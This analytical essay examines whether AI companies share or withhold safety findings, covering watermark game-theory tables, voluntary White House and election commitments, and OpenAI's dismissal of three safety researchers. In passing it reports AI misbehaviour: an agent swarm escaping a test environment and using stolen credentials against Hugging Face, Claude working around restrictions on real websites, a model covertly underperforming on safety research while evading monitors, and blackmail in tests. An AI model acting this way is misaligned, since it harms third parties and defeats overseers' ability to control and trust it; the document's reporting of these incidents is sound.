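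Imagine three AI companies whose models score 90, 60 and 30 on the same safety test. Buyers know the three scores, but not which company got which. They will pay $1 a month for every point they expect a model to have. If no company publishes its score, buyers expect the average of 60 and will pay $60 a month for any of the three models.

| Scores published so far | What buyers will pay for a silent company's model | Who gains by publishing next |
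|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | The company with 90, which gains $30 |
| 90 | $45 | The company with 60, which gains $15 |
| 90 and 60 | $30 | Nobody |

The worst company never has to publish anything. Once the other two have done so, buyers can work out its score from its silence.

This depends on several assumptions that often fail for AI. One is that publishing costs nothing. Suppose staff time, legal advice and the risk of a lawsuit cost $20 a month per customer. The best company still comes out $10 ahead, but the middle one would spend $20 to gain $15, so it stays silent. Buyers then can't distinguish it from the worst.

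Buyers also have to notice that a score is missing. Suppose half of them never think about it and will pay $60 for any model without a published score, while the other half reason as before. The middle company still publishes, but buyers will now pay an average of $45 for the worst company's model, $15 more than if it revealed its score.

Scores also have to be comparable. If each company writes its own test, a company that scores 30 on a hard test can write an easier one and announce a 90. A school choosing a chatbot lacks the staff and computing power to find out which company's test was harder, so it may reasonably ignore both scores.

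Buyers must also care about what the test measures. A commenter on the closed-door essay wrote that, as a customer, they would not care about the catastrophic risks of a supplier's model, because those risks fall on all of humanity whichever supplier they choose. If buyers think this way, they won't pay more for a good score on a weapons test, so even the company with the best score has no commercial reason to publish it. The essayist replied that catastrophic and everyday faults overlap. A model that secretly uses computing power for its own purposes costs its owner money, and may also be more dangerous in other ways. The theory is more likely to work for faults like this.

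Even if every assumption held, the theory would apply only to scores. The company with 90 can charge more by announcing its score. If it also published its technique, rivals could reach 90 too and it would lose its advantage.

Companies do sometimes leave buyers without safety results. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available but had still not published its model card, a document about a model's safety and limits. OpenAI had published the equivalent for its Deep Research model weeks after release. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the Gemini delay (Nolan, 2025). Journalists and politicians paid attention to the missing documents, but the theory requires customers to react, and these reports give no sign that they did.

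### Bad news that companies published

Companies do publish some findings that embarrass them, and they did so several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that existing tests had missed in a model trained for long tasks, which the company had been trying out internally. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring, then restored limited access. It could therefore describe its response when it disclosed the problem, which makes such an admission easier.

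Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, was more uncomfortable because it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The account was candid, though Anthropic may have expected the story to come out anyway, because the websites' owners could have noticed the activity.

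OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November, is harder to reconcile with hoarding. The company found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when it described it as making models more capable. The company's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and it did not find the exact cause. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the problem, so a company that hides unsolved problems would have kept quiet about it. But few of Astra's customers do safety research, so the admission may not have cost OpenAI many sales.

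Such candour can still bring a company bad press. One commenter on the closed-door essay recalled news articles vilifying Claude after Anthropic reported tests in which the model blackmailed people or contacted the authorities, and thought the company was being punished for its openness. Another replied that Anthropic had presented the behaviour as desirable. That seems wrong, since Anthropic's report on the model described locking users out and emailing the police as "concerning extremes". The bad press evidently didn't stop Anthropic from publishing the October account.

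### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff also take findings outside a company, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people whose work involved safety. The dismissals followed a security incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

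News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged “breach of trust”*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the decision to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

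Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they maintain that the investigation was unprecedented, that the company was developing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them.

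According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still check what the models are doing. He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a September news article about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

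The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. An outside investigator needs confidential information, so giving some to METR was not misconduct in itself, but a company can reasonably control which information its staff share. Outsiders can't judge whether Korbak broke a rule without knowing what he sent and what OpenAI had told him beforehand. Wang's explanation doesn't involve METR, which makes it less likely that OpenAI simply dismissed everyone who had been too open with METR. But Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

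The dismissals could discourage openness even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who is unsure whether she may show a worrying test result to METR now has more reason to keep it to herself. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Clear rules would protect both OpenAI's secrets and its staff, so the company has good reason to write them whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

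## Is withholding a collective-action problem?

In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, a blog post from August 2026, Aaronson wrote that OpenAI didn't use its watermark because its leaders worried "mostly" about losing customers to a rival that didn't mark its text. In his earlier essay, this was only one worry "among other things". He had hoped that California would "solve the collective-action problem" by making every company use a watermark.

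In a collective-action problem, every firm would be better off if all acted, but each loses by acting alone. No company gives teachers a detector, but that doesn't prove the companies face such a problem. They may prefer that nobody marks text, in which case a detector would be an external benefit, because it would help teachers but not the companies. Companies should welcome a rule that binds them all if they face a collective-action problem, and resist it if only outsiders would benefit.

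### Three versions of the same choice

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell similar chatbots and each earn $100 million a year. Both have a text watermark ready. To deploy it, a company marks all its chatbot's text and lets outsiders check for the mark. The numbers in this example are only illustrative.

Suppose two companies face a collective-action problem over whether to deploy watermarks. If one deploys alone, it loses customers worth 20 to its rival. Any company that deploys gains 5 from a better reputation. If both deploy, customers have no reason to switch, but each company spends 2 on a shared detection service because, as Srinivasan noted, checking efficiently for every company's watermark takes coordination.

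| | Birch deploys | Birch holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder deploys** | 103 each | Alder 85, Birch 120 |
| **Alder holds back** | Alder 120, Birch 85 | 100 each |

If Birch holds back, Alder earns 100 by holding back too and 85 by deploying. If Birch deploys, Alder earns 120 by holding back and 103 by deploying. So Alder earns more by holding back, whatever Birch does. Birch reasons the same way, so both hold back and earn 100. An agreement to deploy together would raise each company's earnings to 103.

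**An external benefit.** Now take away the reputation gain, perhaps because the public doesn't notice which companies mark their text.

| | Birch deploys | Birch holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder deploys** | 98 each | Alder 80, Birch 120 |
| **Alder holds back** | Alder 120, Birch 80 | 100 each |

Both companies again withhold the watermark, so an outsider would see the same behaviour as before. But an agreement to deploy it would now leave each of them 2 worse off, so neither would sign. Suppose that teachers, editors and readers would together gain 30 from being able to check texts. Joint deployment would then produce a net gain of 26 after subtracting the companies' losses, but the people who gain have no easy way to pay the companies for it. A government would have to require the watermark, or somebody would have to pay for it.

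**A tool worth deploying alone.** This example includes the reputation gain again and assumes that few customers mind the watermark, so a company that deploys alone loses 1 instead of 20.

| | Birch deploys | Birch holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder deploys** | 103 each | Alder 104, Birch 101 |
| **Alder holds back** | Alder 101, Birch 104 | 100 each |

Alder gains 4 by deploying alone, so it needs no agreement. Birch can then raise its earnings from 101 to 103 by following.

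Deploying alone is profitable when the reputation gain is larger than the loss of customers. Following a rival is harder to justify, because the follower gives up the customers it was winning and also pays its share of the detection service. With these numbers, only one company deploys if the loss is between 3 and 5. If the loss is 4, for example, Alder earns 101 by deploying alone, compared with 100 if neither company deploys. Birch then earns 104 by leaving its text unmarked and taking Alder's customers, but only 103 by joining.

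OpenAI's 2023 survey of its users doesn't show which version applied to ChatGPT, because the answers are consistent with losing 3% of total use and with losing 15%. With a reputation gain of 5, OpenAI should have deployed alone if the loss was 3% and held back if it was 15%.

### Would an agreement hold?

Even in a collective-action problem, signing an agreement isn't enough to ensure that both companies deploy. Once Birch deploys, Alder can earn 120 instead of 103 by quietly breaking its word. A penalty of more than 17, such as a fine or the embarrassment of being the only big AI company without a watermark, would remove the temptation. If that embarrassment cost a company 20, it would earn 100 by holding out alone, so each company would prefer to deploy as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

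The companies could also punish each other for breaking the agreement. Suppose Alder breaks it and Birch responds by permanently switching off its own watermark. Alder gains 17 once, then loses 3 in every later period. The threat deters Alder if it values the next period's earnings at 85% or more of this period's. That condition is easy to meet if Birch would notice within a month, but much harder if it would take two years. To catch a rival quickly, Birch would need access to that rival's detector, and companies have been reluctant to give anyone that access.

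Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push AI companies to underinvest in safety. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to the four numbers in the collective-action table. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from acting together (103), lose less when a rival doesn't reciprocate (85), gain less by exploiting a rival's good behaviour (120), and do worse when nobody acts (100). The fifth condition is trust that the other side will cooperate. A company can work on some of these without waiting for a law. For example, a trial in one small country would limit what it could lose by going first.

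In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson suggested that watermarks might become a minimal standard among big internet companies, as robots.txt has. A website can use a robots.txt file to ask search engines not to index it, and the major search engines comply. He thought that fear of lawsuits and a wish to look responsible could lead companies to accept standards like this. But a chatbot company has more reason to drop its watermark than a search engine has to ignore robots.txt. The chatbot company might win customers from every rival that keeps a watermark, while the search engine would gain little except some pages whose owners didn't want them listed.

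Aaronson added that some safety measures make sense only while a few companies are years ahead of everyone else and all agree to behave responsibly. When OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2, refused certain requests, people made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, an open-source model, instead. Competition of this kind could also undo an agreement between Alder and Birch, which leaves each company only 3 better off. If each lost customers worth more than 3 to a third chatbot without a watermark, both would regret signing.

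Some people say they would leave a company that watermarked its output. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted Eleanor Berger, who didn't expect the watermark to do harm but objected on principle to a company altering its output for purposes other than hers. She said that the more this happened, the more she would be "pulled towards using open models". A law could in theory cover those models too, but Alex Selby, commenting on Aaronson's blog post, doubted that anyone could enforce it, because it would have to reach every modified copy on people's own computers. Another commenter, Danylo Yakymenko, feared that the large American AI companies would use watermark rules to shut out competitors. An agreement that was easy for the leaders to keep but impossible for smaller developers would have that effect, whatever its purpose.

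How much these leaks matter depends on what the watermarks are for. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) proposes using them to measure how much AI text circulates. It points out that a few large companies supply most of the market, so persuading them would put watermarks in a significant share of all AI content. A researcher who wants a rough total can tolerate some unmarked text from elsewhere more easily than a company that is losing customers to the source of that text.

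### Who wants the mark?

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) describes the fear of going first much as Aaronson does. A company that adopts watermarks early may lose users who find them restrictive, for instance because someone could use the marks to enforce intellectual property rights. The risk is greater when competitors offer unmarked text. The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no figure for how many users any early adopter has lost.

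It also points out that a company can win praise by announcing a watermark without explaining how it works or letting anyone verify it. In the Alder and Birch example, that company would gain much of the 5 and lose far less than 20, since customers have little to fear from a mark that nobody outside the company can read. An agreement merely to "use watermarks" could therefore solve the companies' own problem and still leave teachers with nothing, because both companies could mark their text, take the credit and keep their detectors to themselves.

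Whether customers object depends on who they are. Susser and colleagues describe several cases. A business that pays for an AI coding tool may welcome a watermark because it helps show how much the staff use the tool, though the staff may see it as surveillance. An AI company that also runs a social network, such as Meta, wants to know what its users do with its models. But when students use a chatbot for homework, or someone uses one to write posts for another company's website, the AI company has "little motivation" to produce evidence that its product was involved.

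The homework case, the one that troubles teachers, looks more like an external benefit than a collective-action problem. Even if every other chatbot carried a watermark, the last company would gain nothing from proving that its product wrote the essay. However, Susser and colleagues reason about typical arrangements and didn't measure any company's costs or gains.

Susser and colleagues do suggest a way to reduce resistance. Suppose a university could learn that a chatbot had written a fifth of its students' essays, but not which ones. No student would face punishment, so students would have much less reason to switch to an unmarked chatbot. A company might then lose so little by deploying alone that it no longer needed its rivals to join in. It might still dislike having the total published, but Susser and colleagues expect it to oppose that less strongly than a rule about individual documents.

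A few educators want the watermark for a different purpose. Mahesh Balan, another commenter on Aaronson's post, wrote that Claremont Graduate University was running its own copy of an open model for students' programming and research assignments, and planned to watermark the output to confirm that students had used that model rather than another. OpenAI's decision to let software developers opt in suits customers like this, who find the watermark useful, without imposing it on those who dislike it. But because the watermark is optional, it won't catch anyone who wants to hide their use of AI.

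### When competition makes AI safer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when customers do want safety. One AI company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer travellers' questions. A chatbot that gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer one.

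The AI company first chooses how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*

where *N* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* is the part of the cost that more data can reduce, and *β* sets how quickly it falls. The remaining cost, *a*, would be there even with perfect training. The effective amount of data is

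*N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*

where *k* is the agency's own data and *n* is the AI company's. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 because general data is less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own customers.

In this model, competition between the agencies generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from the others. That is worth paying for if you own the agency, but for the industry as a whole part of the gain is just customers moving around. Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency's profit responds to its own accident costs more strongly than the industry's total profit does, by a factor of

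(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ* measures how similar their services are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With two agencies and a *γ* of 0.5, the factor is 1.33. If *β* is 1, the amount of safety data grows with the square root of that factor, so the agencies aim for about 15% more than the most profitable level for the industry. With five agencies, they aim for about 53% more.

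The AI company, though, may invest too little. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it recovers only part of the gain through its fees. Suppose it charges by subscription and the agencies still add some training of their own. If negotiation gives the AI company half of the gain and *ρ* is 0.5, the formulas give a safety investment one quarter of the level that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The agencies would be willing to pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates its own fee. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, but it arises between a supplier and its customers, whereas the one Aaronson describes is between rival AI companies.

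As the model illustrates, competition can sometimes promote safety, because it pushes companies towards tools that customers like and away from tools they dislike. Competition should therefore encourage a misuse classifier that keeps a travel chatbot from inventing refund rules. It probably won't encourage a text watermark. The travel agency in the model bears the loss when its chatbot fails, whereas a student who hands in an unmarked essay leaves the problem to the teacher.

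Several of Tsoy's assumptions limit how far the result applies. Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes the chatbot less useful, which leaves out the wrongful refusals that make classifiers unpopular. The model also excludes catastrophic risks. In an appendix, Tsoy considers several competing AI companies and concludes that they would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety. However, that analysis assumes that customers find it difficult to switch, whereas OpenAI feared that they would switch easily. The model covers how much companies spend on safety but not whether they share what they learn. An AI company could train its own chatbot well and still keep the method from competitors.

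### Google's early start

Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, about two years before Anthropic marked Claude's and before the EU's duty applied. It apparently thought the tool was worth deploying alone. Its decision disproves the strongest form of the competition argument, that competitive pressure stops any large AI company from going first.

Users' ratings in Google's large trial didn't differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, but this doesn't establish that customers would have stayed. The trial measured what people thought of the answers, not what they would do if they learned the answers were watermarked. Google's customers also had less to fear than the customers in the tables, because Google let few outsiders use its text detector, although Mowshowitz describes it as public. So Google tested how the market reacts to watermarked text, but not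 how it reacts when teachers can check for the watermark.

Google may also have had more to gain from a watermark than OpenAI. It runs a search engine and other large platforms, where it could use the watermark to recognise its own model's text, much like the companies in Susser and colleagues' social network example. Many people use Gemini inside Google products they already rely on, so leaving is more trouble for them. Either difference could have made a watermark attractive to Google but not to OpenAI.

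OpenAI's response is harder to explain if watermarks drive away almost no customers. In the version where a company that watermarks alone loses only 1, its rival should follow, but OpenAI left ChatGPT unmarked for two more years. The version with a loss of 4 fits better, because one company marks its text and the other prefers not to. But there is no public evidence that people moved from Gemini to ChatGPT to avoid the watermark. OpenAI also had other competitors that didn't mark their text, so Google's decision removed only one of the unmarked alternatives open to OpenAI's customers.

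Anthropic's experience suggests that the loss from going first varies from company to company. Anthropic used a version of Google's method, but its announcement in August 2026 drew an angry response and Google's had not. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to existing hostility towards Anthropic. He adds that many people misunderstood how watermarks work, and that some didn't want others to find out they had used AI. These are his impressions, drawn largely from online posts, and he strongly favours watermarks. But if he is partly right, OpenAI couldn't have predicted its own customers' reaction from Gemini's quiet start.

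### OpenAI's support for AB 3211

In August 2024, about three weeks after confirming that it had a text watermark, OpenAI backed a proposed California law on marking AI content, AB 3211. The Star's *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) reported that OpenAI said in a letter to Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote the bill, that transparency and provenance requirements such as watermarking were important, especially in an election year.

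On its face, this is what a company in a collective-action problem ought to do. If OpenAI was afraid to be the only company marking its text, a law that also bound its competitors would have removed the danger. OpenAI's staff had also written that June that they wanted a plan to influence legislation.

It is much less clear that the bill would have required a watermark in ChatGPT's essays. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists text with audio, images and video as kinds of realistic AI content the bill responded to, but this describes the problem rather than the legal duty. According to the analysis, the bill would have required AI providers to give consumers a tool to identify content from their systems. Large online platforms would have had to disclose where content came from and label what was inauthentic, and makers of recording devices would also have faced requirements.

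OpenAI's letter appears to have been mainly about images. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote of helping people avoid confusing human-made content with "photorealistic" AI content. OpenAI had been attaching content credentials to its DALL·E 3 images since early that year, so it had an obvious interest in a rule for images that might require little more of it while creating new work for competitors. The letter is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI would accept common rules for images, but weak evidence that it wanted them for text.

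AB 3211 never became law. California enacted another bill that year, SB 942, but it required marks only in audiovisual content, "for some reason exempting text", as Aaronson complained. If the big AI companies saw text watermarking as a collective-action problem, they had a good reason to lobby against that exemption. A public record of what each company told legislators about text would be more informative than the letter on AB 3211.

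### Why OpenAI left text unmarked outside Europe

The same law bound OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but OpenAI limited ChatGPT's default marking to the EU while Google and Anthropic were marking text far beyond Europe. In August, Mowshowitz had told users who disliked Claude's watermark that switching to ChatGPT wouldn't help because it would mark text too, but he turned out to be wrong for people outside the EU.

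OpenAI's choice is difficult to reconcile with a tool worth deploying alone, unless the company seriously doubted that the watermark was ready. The choice is consistent with a collective-action problem, even though rivals had already acted. In the collective-action table, Alder earns 120 by holding back after Birch deploys and 103 by joining in. A company in that position joins only when something binds it, and outside the EU nothing bound OpenAI. The only collective-action explanation that the decision contradicts is the milder one, that OpenAI was willing to deploy once its rivals did.

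A benefit that goes to people outside the company explains the decision equally well. A company that gains nothing from a watermark will deploy it only where the law requires it.

OpenAI's stated reason, that it wanted to learn from one region first, may also be true. A watermark has to be maintained for as long as people want to check old documents. Phan and colleagues point out that a company that changes its keys must still be able to check text against the old ones. It must also keep track of the software each version of the watermark depends on, or it may be unable to verify text from earlier models. A company might reasonably want to try this on a smaller scale. But Google had been running a text watermark for two years by then, so the practical difficulties can't have been prohibitive for a company of OpenAI's size.

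Companies may also be waiting because of political uncertainty. Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies hesitate to invest in watermarks when the rules may soon change, and they cite President Trump's decision in 2025 to revoke an executive order that had promoted them. That could explain why a company would be reluctant to build a watermark for the American market, but it is less convincing if the company has already built one for Europe.

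Anthropic may provide a clearer test of whether a company would watermark text without a legal requirement. It watermarks Claude's text worldwide partly because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic might limit it if it had a way to do so and decided that watermarking everywhere was a mistake. If Anthropic gained that ability and still kept the watermark everywhere, the company probably finds it worth having without a law. If it removed the watermark outside Europe, worldwide watermarking would look more like a side effect of the EU's rule.

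OpenAI's plan to release its watermarking method as open-source software is weak evidence for the collective-action explanation. The release would make it easier for competitors to mark their text, and a company that wanted to remain the unmarked alternative wouldn't obviously want to help them. But publishing the code also earns goodwill and commits OpenAI to nothing outside Europe. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI asked for an American law requiring every chatbot company to mark text, because a company that preferred a world without watermarks would have no reason to ask for that.

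## Have voluntary promises changed what companies release?

A company that is afraid to go first can still publicly promise to share its safety work or mark its models' output. AI companies have made several such promises since 2018, and the ones they kept best were mostly promises to do things they already had some reason to do.

In its 2018 Charter, one of the oldest such promises, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and to promoting "the broad adoption of such research" by other developers. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research in future, but would also make sharing safety research more important.

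Little that OpenAI could do would clearly break this promise, which has no deadline, outside checker or penalty. If OpenAI published nine safety papers and withheld a tenth paper, it could still say it was driving adoption, and outsiders wouldn't know the tenth existed. Withholding the text watermark doesn't clearly count as a breach either, since OpenAI could call the watermark an unfinished product rather than research.

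A much more specific clause in the Charter said that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and there is no public sign that it has ever applied the clause.

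In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He made no pledge to share safety research or to step aside for a rival, though he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems. He didn't mention the Charter, so it is unclear whether its pledges still apply, even though he promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He argued that a company has to update its positions as it learns, and pointed out that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, had been misplaced. This is a fair reason to revise a promise about releasing models, but it doesn't explain why sharing safety research would have become a worse idea.

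### The White House commitments left out text

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The fifth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content is AI-generated", but it did not mention text.

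Leaving out text mattered a great deal for OpenAI, which finished its text watermark around the time it signed. If the commitment had covered text, OpenAI would have promised to watermark the writing of each later model more powerful than GPT-4. The document doesn't explain the omission, and no public record shows who wanted it.

Even for pictures and sound, the wording gave companies a lot of leeway. The commitment applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, and only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, so a company that was slow to develop one had no obligation in the meantime. Companies promised to "develop tools or APIs" for recognising their own content (an API lets other software use a program), but they didn't promise to let anyone else use them. So OpenAI did not break the promise in 2024 when it built an image detector and gave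 it only to approved testers.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises. KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reported that Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, acknowledged that the agreements didn't define any recourse if a company fell short. He said the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them. The most likely penalty in practice was bad publicity, and even that required a clear breach. For example, the companies had promised to publish a safety report for every significant new model in scope, but set no deadline. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without its model card, it could answer critics who called the report late by saying it had never promised a date.

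### How well did companies keep them?

The most thorough check is an academic paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

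The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for six of the commitments show how uneven the record was:

| Commitment | Average score | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mark audio and visual content | 92% | Whether a file carries the mark |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | The report itself |
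| Share information about risks | 53% | Who belongs to a forum, but not what members tell each other |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | Only what the company describes |
| Reward outsiders who find faults | 34% | The rules of the scheme |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 23% | Very little |

The 92% figure overstates the industry's performance, because companies that made no image or sound models, including Anthropic, got full marks by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

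OpenAI scored 100% for provenance while its text watermark went unused. The score is fair because the promise didn't cover text, but a reader who saw only the score could easily conclude that OpenAI was using every provenance tool it had.

Some of the lower scores are less reliable than they look. The White House text asked companies either to set up rewards for people who report faults or to include AI systems in their existing reward schemes. Wang and colleagues gave a point for each, so a company that did only one scored 50%, even though it had done what was asked. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, so giving full credit for either would raise the average from 34% to 50%. The paper also gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%, because it gives Palantir a zero in one part and full marks in another.

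A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had acted. This is a serious limitation for security, where companies have good reasons to keep quiet, but less so for a reward scheme, which is useless unless people know about it.

Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without specifying that the program covered its AI systems. More helpfully, Anthropic published a page that matched each commitment to what it had done.

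### Why the image promise held

Marking images was easy and inexpensive because OpenAI and others could attach content credentials under an existing standard, and few customers minded. The promise was also specific enough that a journalist could check whether a company had kept it by downloading a picture. "Empowering trust and safety teams" is harder to do and to verify. A company has to give up money or managers' authority to do it properly, nobody knows how much power is enough, and outsiders can't see what happens in internal meetings. Wang and colleagues found adequate evidence of it at only two companies, Google and Inflection.

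Self-interest also helped companies keep some promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also served to advertise them. Of the eight companies with image or sound models, six sat on the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind content credentials, so they had their own reasons to want the standard to succeed.

It is hard to say how much the promises changed. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the group that joined in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI began attaching credentials to its DALL·E 3 images about half a year after signing. The promise may have brought that forward, or the company might have done it anyway. Telling which would require a record of what each company was planning in June 2023.

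### An accord that ended with the year

In February 2024, technology companies announced another promise at the Munich Security Conference. The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) set the goal of attaching provenance signals "where appropriate and technically feasible". It defined deceptive content as audio, video and images, which again left out text, and it excluded products meant mainly for businesses. Signatories also agreed to explore ways to share their best tools with each other. Their specific commitments ran only "through 2024".

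The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". A year later, in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it examined what the 27 signatories had reported about their progress. It found that 85% had given some information to Mark Warner, a US senator who had written to them. Fewer than half had sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 had answered the center's own request. When companies replied, they addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average.

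Six of the signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded every time. Some replies were substantial, such as Google's, which listed election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. Others were thin. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation but described nothing it had done there. Adobe's entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* opened with its role in founding two content-credentials groups, both older than the accord. The signatories had never agreed on what to measure, and no auditor could check their answers.

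Tests in 2026 suggest that the effort didn't last. Ahmed's team reported that most of the popular chatbots it tested couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The marks may still have been there, because a chatbot can't find a watermark unless its maker connects it to the detector. But many voters would ask a chatbot first, and the marks don't help them there. In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated a spring test of six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*). Democratic lawmakers accused technology firms of "backsliding" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*).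 The accord's commitments had expired almost two years earlier, so none of this broke them.

### Sharing between competitors

The industry has come closest to promising to share findings with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that in March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement drafted by the Forum to exchange information on "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum in 2024, but the essay doesn't list them among the signatories.

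From what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover fixes. Suppose Google discovers a prompt that gets past the safeguards of every large model, then trains a classifier that blocks it. The agreement would cover a warning about the prompt, but Google could apparently keep the classifier to itself. The warning would still help rivals, who could start building their own defence at once. But a company that withholds its best safety techniques for commercial reasons could sign this agreement without changing its behaviour.

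It is also unclear how binding the agreement is. The other members can't easily tell when one has withheld a discovery, and the public can't tell at all. The Forum has good reason to keep the details of attacks secret, but it could publish how many warnings each member sends each year, which would at least show if a member had sent none.

### What the AI Safety Index can support

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and more recent assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which wants AI companies to be far more cautious. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, and averaged the areas to get each company's overall score.

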